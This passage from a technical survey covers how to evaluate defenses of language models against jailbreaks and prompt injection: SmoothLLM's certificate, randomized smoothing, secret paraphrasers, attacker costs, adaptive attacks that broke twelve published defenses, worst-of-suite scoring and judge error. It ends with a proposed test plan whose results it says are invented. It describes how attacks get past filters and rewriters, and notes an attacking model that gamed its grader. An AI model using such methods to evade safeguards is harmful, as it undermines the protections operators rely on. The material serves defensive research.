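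Randomness makes it harder to find an attack by submitting queries. If a rewriter's choices vary, an attacker who edits a prompt and gets a better answer can't tell whether the edit helped or the paraphrase was favorable by chance. The attacker has to average over several replies, which takes more queries.

Randomness also makes a defense harder to test. A 2019 image defense called Barrage of Random Transforms applied a random selection of transformations to each image, and its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), the attack used in the original evaluation approximated the gradients poorly, which made the defense look much stronger than it was. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their own tests that adding randomness rarely helps a defense unless the design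 uses it in a principled way.

Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that defenses should avoid randomness where possible. When they fixed the noise added to each image, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the ordinary version. Alternating between three noise patterns was enough to match the ordinary version. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. However, later attacks cut the ordinary version's accuracy to about 46%, so the attack in this test was weak, and the results may reflect the attack more than the purifier. Liu and colleagues, who let the attacker know DiffPure's random choices, reached the opposite conclusion.

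### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a voting defense with a certificate. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random, for example by swapping them for other characters. The language model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. The system then returns a random answer from the majority group.

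SmoothLLM came from the observation that changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters was enough to make most suffixes fail. With more than six copies of the prompt and enough swapped characters, it cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the random changes break the attack in any one copy. If the copies are independent, the probability that the defense succeeds is

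$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Each term is the probability that the attack breaks in exactly $t$ copies. The sum starts at half of $N$ because a tie counts as a win for the defense. With ten copies, the attack therefore has to survive in at least six to succeed.

If $\alpha$ is 0.7, ten copies give about 95% protection. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, they give about 0.2%, which is worse than using one copy.

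The 95% also applies to a single submission. An attacker who submits the same prompt 20 times, with new random changes each time, would have about a 62% chance of getting through at least once.

To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the suffix, and the defense swaps $c$ characters. If every swap produces a different character, then

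$$\alpha = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{c-i}}{\binom{m}{c}}$$

The sum is the chance that fewer than $k$ of the swaps land in the suffix, so $\alpha$ is the chance that at least $k$ do. The table applies both formulas to a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and a defense that swaps 24 characters in each of ten copies.

| Changes needed to break the attack ($k$) | Chance of breaking it in one copy ($\alpha$) | Protection with ten copies |
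|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 58% | 80% |
| 12 | 25% | 8% |
| 15 | 3% | Almost 0% |

On average, ten of the 24 swaps land in the suffix. Protection falls from nearly complete to nearly absent as the number of changes needed to break the attack rises from slightly below ten to slightly above it. An attacker who could make a suffix survive four more changes would defeat the defense.

The defender could respond by swapping more characters, but this also damages ordinary prompts. Changing 5% of the characters lowered accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

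### Does the certificate's condition hold?

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the condition on Vicuna and Llama 2 and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, attack success fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. In one test on Llama 2, the curve that fitted their results was

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = 0.165\,e^{-0.112k} + 0.043$$

This gives about 10% after ten changes. If the curve holds beyond the tested range, attack success never falls below 4.3%, no matter how many characters the defense changes.

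They proposed a weaker condition, under which the attack survives $k$ or more changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This multiplies the formula for $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$ and turns it into a lower bound. The difference is small for a fragile suffix. With $k=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the guaranteed protection in the example above is still 99.6%.

A bigger problem is how to estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest using the success rates of known attacks, but those rates are averages over many suffixes. A 5% average could mean that one suffix in 20 nearly always survives. The vote would then offer almost no protection against that suffix, and an attacker could find it by trial and error. Their analysis also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense.

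Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. The defense has no useful gradient, so they ran GCG against a differentiable substitute that randomly changes tokens instead of characters, then used the resulting suffixes on the real system. These suffixes did no better than ones optimized for the undefended model. Robey and colleagues took this as evidence of robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues had taken the same pattern in ME-Net's tests as a sign that its designers had chosen the wrong attack.

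The certificate doesn't cover fluent jailbreaks. A role-play story has no separate suffix and keeps its meaning after a few typos, so $\alpha$ is close to zero. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 in experiments, but no guarantee backs this result. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, SmoothLLM had no clear benefit against public jailbreaks.

Erase-and-Check, another defense in that audit, has a certificate with a more useful condition. The defense deletes up to $d$ tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on what remains after each deletion. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the deletions leaves the original request, so the defense catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches the plain request.

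This holds for every suffix of that length, however well the attacker optimized it. The condition limits the attack's form and doesn't assume that the attack is fragile. But it doesn't cover fluent jailbreaks, because deleting the end of a story doesn't uncover a plain request. In the audit, the attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defense erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

### Randomized smoothing for images

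SmoothLLM is based on randomized smoothing, an image defense whose best-known version Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies (more than half) gets the winning label, then no change to the image smaller than

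$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $R$ is a straight-line distance and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula works because moving an image a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with the winning label can change only by a limited amount.

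For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, that allows a change of about 3/255 to each value. The standard test allows changes of up to 8/255, so an attack could go well outside the certified region. Within that region, the guarantee covers every possible change, including those from attacks not yet invented.

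The defender can estimate $p$ for each incoming image by classifying enough noisy copies of it. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends instead on $k$, a property of the attacker's suffix. The defender can't measure $k$ from the prompt, and the attacker has an incentive to make it large.

Estimating $p$ reliably also takes many copies. Pratap and colleagues point out that, at the usual 95% confidence level, even a unanimous vote can't establish that $p$ is above one half with fewer than six copies. If ten copies all agree, the formula they use shows only that $p$ is above about 0.69. Robey and colleagues note that image smoothing uses hundreds or thousands of copies per input. That would be very expensive with a large language model.

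Text can be certified the way images are when the task limits how much an attacker can change. Self-Denoised Smoothing, another defense in the audit, certifies classifiers of film reviews and news stories against attacks that replace a limited number of words. Each of those texts has an original version and a correct label. The defense offers no certificate against jailbreaks, which have neither.

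### Secret rewriters

An operator could also keep the rewriter secret. Jain and colleagues argue that researchers should take such gray-box defenses more seriously, because many deployed systems already depend on secrecy. They cite Apple's Face ID, which recognizes a phone's owner, and YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted material in uploaded videos. Both get much of their security from keeping their models' parameters private.

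Secrecy would hinder the two-stage attack that Jain and colleagues designed, because the second search requires the paraphraser's parameters. Without them, the attacker would have to optimize on another model and hope that the result also works on the secret one.

Kerckhoffs's principle, however, is that a cipher may depend on a secret key but not on a secret design, because people can replace a key much more easily than a whole system. Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883 among his rules for military ciphers.

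A rewriter's parameters make a poor secret key because they are expensive to replace if they leak, and an attacker doesn't need to guess them exactly. A decryption key with one wrong digit produces nonsense, but an attack built on a similar purifier often works. When Lee and Kim attacked a diffusion purifier using gradients from a different denoising method, the attack was only slightly weaker. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adversarial images made against one simple diffusion purifier fooled the classifier behind eight others 80.4% of the time on average.

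Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can use a public purifier as a stand-in for a private one. They also conclude that switching randomly among several purifiers may add little security, because one adversarial image can work against all of them. The attacker still needs a suitable stand-in, since images made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion purifiers.

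Researchers have also proposed using secret keys to protect preprocessing. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposed hiding the design of an image classifier's preprocessing step and protecting different preprocessing functions with different keys. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that hiding an ordinary preprocessing step isn't enough, because few choices are common and attackers can often estimate which one a system uses. It proposes encrypting each file with AES, a standard cipher, before it reaches the model that identifies file types for a malware detection system. That model would then have to learn from encrypted files. An existing language model can't read encrypted text, so a similar defense for prompts would require training a model for each key. This would remove a rewriter's main advantage, which is that it needs no retraining.

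Nasr and colleagues tested two text defenses that rely on a secret, though both try to detect prompt injections rather than rewrite them. One, MELON, runs an AI agent a second time with a hidden task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON concludes that the call came from an injection. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense, because some of the injections it found happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker knew the design, success rose to 95%, so keeping the design secret made some difference.

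It is still unclear whether attacks transfer from one text rewriter to another. Jain and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2023, and none of the adaptive tests in the previous section measured it. Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker the exact paraphraser used in the defense, and the rewriters in the tests by Chang and colleagues never changed the attacker's own text. A test like the one by Wang and colleagues would optimize attacks against one paraphraser and try them on several others.

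Whether an attack on one paraphraser works on another probably depends on the kind of attack. A meaningless string that makes one paraphraser copy it is likely to depend on that model's parameters, so it may fail on another. A fluent attack has a better chance, because every good paraphraser is meant to preserve meaning. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for images, that purifiers designed for the same goal tend to be sensitive to the same changes. If this is right, keeping a rewriter secret protects it mainly against meaningless strings, which rewriting already handles best.

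### The attacker's costs

Jain and colleagues propose judging text defenses by how much computation an attacker needs. They allowed every attack in their tests 513,000 model evaluations. They argue that, because attacks on text already take much more computation than attacks on images, a defense that raises the amount much further is valuable even if it can't stop every attack. They also ask whether researchers could prove a minimum amount of computation needed to attack a given defense, which would be a new kind of certificate.

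Nasr and colleagues assume instead that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. They accept that computational difficulty can provide security, as it does in cryptography. But they don't consider a defense secure in that sense if an attacker can break it in 24 hours with a cluster of graphics processors.

Attacking a random paraphraser can take far less computation than searching for an encryption key. Trying every 128-bit key, a common length for AES, would take $2^{128}$ attempts. The budget of 513,000 evaluations is about $2^{19}$. If a random paraphraser forces the attacker to test every candidate 20 times, the total is about $2^{23}$. Even if each evaluation takes a trillion arithmetic operations, or about $2^{40}$, the whole attack takes about $2^{63}$ operations. The key search would still take more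 than $10^{19}$ times as many steps.

The compute needed to break a defense also depends on the best attack found so far, and it can fall quickly. In September 2023, Jain and colleagues cited DiffPure as a preprocessing defense that nobody had broken, although they noted signs that it was insecure and that attacking it merely took too much compute. Lee and Kim had already published a computationally feasible attack that March, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 47%. Similarly, Faster-GCG needs an eighth as many evaluations as GCG.

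An attacker can also switch to a cheaper method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that PAIR needed an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03 to find a successful jailbreak. A rewriter that makes GCG a thousand times more expensive gives no protection against an attacker who uses PAIR, unless it also makes PAIR much harder.

Defenses also require queries. Robey and colleagues compare the 256,000 queries GCG makes to produce one suffix with the 20 or fewer SmoothLLM makes to process one prompt. They describe the defense as five to six orders of magnitude more efficient, but with 2 to 20 copies of each prompt, their figures give a factor of 12,800 to 128,000, or four to five orders of magnitude.

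That comparison also leaves out how often each side must make its queries. The attacker can reuse a suffix after finding it once, while the defender makes extra queries for every prompt from every user. With 20 copies, SmoothLLM makes 19 extra queries per prompt, so the defender's extra queries outnumber the attacker's queries after about 13,500 prompts, which a large service would receive quickly.

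Making attacks harder still helps against people who wouldn't put in much effort. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, even though a determined attacker can get past them. A rewriter that stops copied GCG suffixes is useful in the same way. Cost matters more when each victim requires a new attack. If an attacker can steal only a few dollars from each victim and has to spend more than that on each attempt, the attack isn't worth making. If one prompt works on everyone, the attacker can spread the cost of finding it over all the victims.

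Secrecy and randomness can make an attack easier for the operator to detect and stop. An attacker with a copy of the whole system can run millions of tests in private. If the rewriter is secret and no public model is a good substitute, the attacker has to search on the live service, where the operator can count failed attempts and block accounts. Randomness makes that search take more attempts.

The benefit depends on each attempt having a low success rate. If an attack works 1% of the time and the operator blocks an account after ten attempts, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding with each account. If it works 30% of the time, the chance is 97%. Blocking accounts also does little against a prompt injection on a public web page, because the attempts come from the accounts of the people whose agents read the page.

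## Which evaluation standards from vision apply to text?

Most of the standards for testing image defenses apply to text, though some need changes. Three have no direct equivalent.

| Standard from vision | Does it apply to text? | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the whole system | Yes, unchanged | More parts to include |
| Adapt the attack to the defense | Yes, unchanged | People have to attack as well as programs |
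| Average over randomness | With changes | Average scores, not gradients |
| Check that the attack has converged | With changes | A flat curve is weaker evidence |
| Check that a stronger attacker does no worse | Yes, unchanged | None |
| Count the worst result over several attacks | Yes, unchanged | Judge errors add up |
| Report the utility cost | With changes | No single measure covers it |
| Limit the size of the change | No | Text has no agreed norm |
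| Check that an unlimited attack succeeds | No | Some systems have no working attack to find |
| Run a cheap standard suite | No | Text attacks are slow and need tuning |

### Attacking the whole system

Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to include every component of a defense in the attack if they can, especially preprocessing functions. In a rewriting defense, the components are the rewriter, its instructions, any filters and the template that wraps the text for the main model. An attacker can still search on one part at a time, as in the two-stage attack on a paraphraser, but the finished prompt has to work against the complete system.

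Mistakes in assembling the system can distort the results. *Blind, Not Weak*, a July 2026 study of models that accept images and text, describes one such mistake in its own tests of Semantic Smoothing and another defense. Both defenses check the user's request as part of their decision. The test program initially gave them the request in plain words, but the attacker had sent it in encoded form, so a real defense would never see the plain version. Correcting this changed the attack success rate by −4 to +7 percentage points.

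The attacker's objective also has to fit the whole system. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations used inconsistent ones. GCG's usual objective is inconsistent when a paraphraser rewrites the prompt first. It rewards a cooperative opening, which the main model will also give to a harmless prompt if the paraphraser drops the forbidden request. A better objective scores how well the final answer fulfills the original request.

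### Adapting to the defense: twelve broken defenses

Carlini and colleagues say that running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough to test a defense, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* provides the strongest evidence that this also holds for language models. In it, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of whose designers had reported attack success near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of those defenses.

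The defenses fall into four groups:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction optimized to prevent harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for malicious text.
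- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

None of the 12 defenses paraphrases or retokenizes its input, so the study is more direct evidence for adaptive testing as a standard than for any conclusion about rewriting defenses.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack and chose the ones they thought most likely to work on each defense. They used a gradient attack, GCG, only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three families.

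In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model generates an attack, receives the defended system's answer and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on a case, training adjusts the attacking model toward the attacks that scored well. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the defended model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

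The third family of attacks is search. Gemini 2.5 Pro revises promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. The table shows this attack's results on 80 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
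|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while the search attack hijacked the model in three-quarters of cases. Testing with only the static template would have missed this vulnerability.

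Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than sampling error for 80 cases would explain. The researchers expect the attack would succeed more often against GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget, but they didn't test this.

### Testing with people

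In the fourth attack family, people write the attacks. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for AI agents and watched each agent's reasoning and tool calls. They didn't know whether a defense was in place, or which one. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

The competition and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%. This comparison favors the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search attack had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack, which beat the other two participants.

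The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard probably didn't make attacks easier. The contest rewarded short prompts, so people who had found a working attack had a reason to submit shorter versions of it. Counting the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds avoids this problem.

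Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers about every defense in the system. They advise academic researchers to spend time attacking their own defenses by hand and to release code that makes it easy for others to do the same. When the defense is a paraphraser, testers should also be able to see the paraphrases, so they can tell which parts of a prompt survive.

### Averaging and convergence

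Where EOT averages gradients, a text attacker usually has to average scores over several paraphrases of each candidate prompt. If each score is only a success or a failure, this takes many samples. Suppose one prompt works 40% of the time and another 30%. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the number of paraphrases of each prompt has to be about

$$n \approx \frac{4\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{0.1^2} = 180$$

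Partial credit gives a search more information than a record of only success or failure. Nasr and colleagues had a model grade each attempt because, they note, their search would otherwise have been little better than random.

The evaluator should then test the chosen prompt on new paraphrases, because the prompt may have scored well on the earlier ones by luck. The evaluator should also report results for both a single submission and several, since a real attacker can usually retry.

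An evaluator can check whether an image attack has converged by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the model's accuracy keeps falling. With text, an attack's success rate can level off even when other attacks would still work. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues usually leveled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet human attackers succeeded in the scenarios where it had failed. Its results also varied a lot from run to run. An evaluator should therefore restart the search several times and try a different kind of attack when additional queries stop helping.

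### A stronger attacker should do no worse

An attacker who learns about a defense can ignore that knowledge and use the old attack, so knowing more can't reduce the best possible success rate. If an adaptive attack does worse than a static one, the adaptive attack is weak. This reasoning applies to text as well as images.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules that a language model writes and updates. The researchers designed an adaptive attack that presents the harmful action as routine, hoping the model would permit it. Progent cut a standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did even worse, at 2.6%. The researchers suggest that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to act on the injection. They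 acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

At a minimum, a corrected evaluation would credit the attacker with the better attack for each group of tasks. The adaptive attack did slightly better on banking tasks (3.7% against 1.9%), though the difference could be noise. The standard attack did better on Slack tasks (10.8% against 4.2%), and neither worked on the third group. Taking the better attack for each group gives an average of 4.8%, higher than either attack alone. Choosing separately for each case could raise this further.

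### The worst result over several attacks

Attackers can also choose a different attack for each request. AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks on image classifiers, allows for this by counting an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. *Blind, Not Weak* applies the same rule to jailbreaks. If $B$ is the set of forbidden requests, $A$ is the set of attacks, and $s_a(b)$ is 1 when attack $a$ works on request $b$ and 0 otherwise, then the worst-of-suite success rate is

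$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\max_{a \in A} s_a(b)$$

If three attacks each succeed on 10 of the same 100 requests, and no two succeed on the same request, the average success rate is 10% but the worst-of-suite rate is 30%.

The study used 11 attacks that disguise a request, for example as a logic problem, a programming task or text inside an image. With no defense, at least one of them succeeded on 89% of the 100 requests tested on a small model called Qwen2.5-VL. Against Semantic Smoothing, this worst-of-suite rate rose from 81% with five summaries per prompt to 83% with ten, while the average success rate for a single attack fell from 23.5% to 22.0%. A researcher who reported only the average would have concluded that the extra summaries helped slightly.

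Averages also obscure large differences between attacks. Summarizing cut the success rate of an attack that hides the request in a programming task from 59% to 2%, but the rate for an attack that scatters the request across a grid of text in an image rose from 34% to 51%. Semantic Smoothing rewrites only text and passes images through unchanged, and six of the 11 attacks use images, so 81% overstates its weakness as a text defense. The most successful of the five text attacks succeeded on 42% of requests, so the worst-of-suite rate for text alone must be at least 42%.

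Adding an attack to a suite can only raise this score or leave it the same. The score is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and results from different suites aren't comparable. Evaluators should also check that each attack prompt contains an attack. One of the 11 attacks used a language model to translate requests into classical Chinese, and the model refused to translate 26 of the 100 requests. Those 26 prompts could only fail, which made every defense look slightly better.

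### Utility cost

The main drawback of defending an image classifier is lower accuracy on clean images. A rewriting defense has several kinds of drawbacks, so an evaluator needs several measures. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard resisted the search attack best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%.

Semantic Smoothing had the opposite problem in *Blind, Not Weak*. On Qwen2.5-VL, it stopped few attacks but didn't raise the refusal rate for harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, which was 24%. On InternVL3, attacks succeeded 83% of the time and the system refused 50% of the harmless prompts. InternVL3 already refused 53% of them with no defense, so the high refusal rate came from the model.

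Those refusal rates come from a narrow sample. The benchmark file groups its prompts by category, and the researchers took the first hundred, which covered only two of its ten categories, deception and harassment. Across the systems they tested, refusal rates were typically about ten points higher for deception than for harassment. They later used a balanced sample for their main results but did not retest Semantic Smoothing on it.

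### What replaces the norm limit?

A norm limit on changes to an image is meant to keep the image's true label the same. Limiting the number of changed words wouldn't do this for a text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. A text can also be completely rewritten without changing its meaning.

Even outside language, Carlini and colleagues don't treat small changes as essential. For malware, they say, the altered program must still do its damage while evading detection. They do insist that a defense's designers state which attackers it is meant to stop, because otherwise no experiment could show that it had failed.

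One proposal for text is to specify which text the attacker controls, how long it can be, how many queries the attacker gets and what feedback comes back, instead of limiting how far the text can differ from an original. For a prompt injection, the attacker might control one product review of up to 200 words on an otherwise fixed page. For a spam filter, people would also have to confirm that the altered message is still spam. Reporting attack success rates at several query limits would show how quickly the defense weakens as the attacker gets more attempts.

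### What replaces the unlimited attack?

An unlimited attack failed against Defense-GAN, which hinted at gradient masking. The same test can mislead for text because a system may have no working attack. For example, a chatbot that refuses everything is secure against prompts of any length. Nasr and colleagues excluded one group of agent defenses for a similar reason. Those agents plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, so an injection couldn't have succeeded in most of the scenarios.

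An evaluator still needs to know whether an attack is capable of succeeding. Three control tests could replace the unlimited attack, and this combination is also a proposal:

1. Remove the rewriter and run the same attack. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended system is uninformative.
2. Ask the model directly to do what the attacker wants. When Narisetty and colleagues found that no injection worked on one group of tasks even without a defense, they checked whether the agent could carry out the injected actions at all. It could perform three of the six when asked directly. The zero was therefore partly due to the agent's limited ability and told them nothing about Progent.
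3. Plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. For example, the evaluator could build a test version of the rewriter that copies one kind of passage word for word, without giving the search program any hint. The 2023 test of ARCA on problems with known solutions worked in a similar way.

### What replaces AutoAttack?

AutoAttack's attacks need no tuning, so researchers can run it on a new image classifier without designing an attack themselves. It catches many weak defenses with little effort and lets researchers compare results, but it isn't enough for every defense, as the DiffPure results showed.

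No text attack is as reliable, or takes as little compute, as the standard attacks on image models. GCG is slow, and Nasr and colleagues' search needs repeated calls to a large language model. A fixed suite of text attacks also soon becomes outdated, because developers can train a model or write a filter to stop the attacks in it. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as a target for defenses.

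Another proposal is that evaluators could use a fixed suite of attacks as an entry test. It might contain public jailbreaks, one recent token optimizer, one search guided by a language model and a few ways of encoding requests, all with published versions and budgets. Only a defense that passes would go on to face an adaptive attack designed for it, and its designers would not present the suite result as evidence of robustness against adaptive attackers.

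### When the judge is wrong

The language models that usually judge whether a jailbreak worked make mistakes. For *Blind, Not Weak*, the researchers labeled 100 answers by hand and found 62 harmful. Their judge model missed 14 of those and wrongly flagged two of the 38 safe answers. It agreed with the hand labels 84% of the time. Since chance alone would give about 50% agreement, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which rescales the figure so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

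$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.68$$

Known error rates allow a rough correction. If the judge flags a share $\alpha$ of safe answers and misses a share $\beta$ of harmful ones, a measured success rate $m$ corresponds to a true rate of

$$p = \frac{m - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.23$, a measured rate of 40% implies a true rate of about 49%. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are probably higher than they would be for typical answers, because the researchers deliberately included 30 answers on which several judge models had disagreed.

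False alarms especially distort worst-of-suite scores, since one is enough to count a request as broken. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers independently, 11 failed attacks would produce at least one false success for 43% of requests. False alarms probably inflated the scores much less in this study. One attack used a code that the undefended model couldn't read, and the judge counted only 1% of those attempts as successes.

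An optimizer can also exploit the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, their attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defense. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none relied on a flaw in the scoring.

If a rewriter turns a forbidden request into a harmless one, the main model may give a full answer that is useless to the attacker. To avoid counting such an answer as a successful attack, the judge should compare it with the attacker's original request, not with the paraphrase.

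### A plan for testing a paraphraser

Suppose a company is deciding whether to put a paraphraser in front of its chatbot to stop jailbreaks. The following plan is a proposal, and all its results are invented.

1. Define the attacker: a user who knows the design, can run a copy of the paraphraser, can submit 1,000 prompts per forbidden request and sees only the final answers.
2. Collect 250 forbidden requests and 500 harmless prompts, spread evenly over topics. Include some harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Use 50 of the forbidden requests to develop attacks and keep 200 for the final test.
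3. Send the 200 requests undisguised, with and without the paraphraser. This is the no-attack baseline.
4. Run public jailbreaks as a static attack, then three adaptive attacks: a token search that tries to make the paraphraser output a chosen string, a language model that revises prompts based on the chatbot's answers, and human testers who can see the paraphrases. Restart the automated attacks until further runs stop breaking new requests.
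5. Run every attack on the chatbot without the paraphraser as a control.
6. Build a filter-only version, in which the paraphraser blocks whatever it refuses to rewrite but the chatbot receives the original wording of everything else. Adapt the attacks to this version separately.
7. Record whether the paraphraser refused, the chatbot refused, or the chatbot gave a harmless or harmful answer. Use new paraphrases for the final test, and have people check every success and a sample of the failures.

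The table shows possible results for the 200 requests, with one submission each. "Search" is the attack by a language model.

| Test | Paraphraser refused | Chatbot refused | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no paraphraser | – | 186 | 4 | 10 |
| No attack, paraphraser | 60 | 122 | 4 | 14 |
| Static attack, no paraphraser | – | 50 | 10 | 140 |
| Static attack, paraphraser | 70 | 104 | 8 | 18 |
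| Search, no paraphraser | – | 14 | 6 | 180 |
| Search, paraphraser | 30 | 56 | 14 | 100 |
| Search, filter-only version | 40 | 20 | 10 | 130 |

The paraphraser does much better on the static test than under the search attack. On the static test, it cuts attack success from 70% to 9%, close to the 7% for undisguised requests. Under the search attack, success falls only from 90% to 50%, with a margin of error of about seven points. The filter-only version lowers success under the search attack to 65%, so blocking accounts for 25 points of the 40-point drop and rewriting for 15.

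The company would then combine the attacks, counting a request as broken if any of them succeeded. If the token search and the human testers broke 24 requests that the language model had not, this worst-of-suite rate with the paraphraser would be 62%. Submitting each prompt ten times might raise it further.

Finally, the company would look at the harmless prompts. Suppose the chatbot alone refuses 40 of the 500, but when the paraphraser is added, the chatbot refuses 45 and the paraphraser refuses another 30. Refusals would rise from 8% to 15%, mostly because of the paraphraser. The filter-only version would also make those 30 refusals, but it would leave every other prompt unchanged and could run alongside the chatbot without delaying it. If the filter-only version's worst-of-suite rate were 70%, the company would have to decide whether the extra eight points of protection from rewriting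 justified slower and less accurate answers for everyone.
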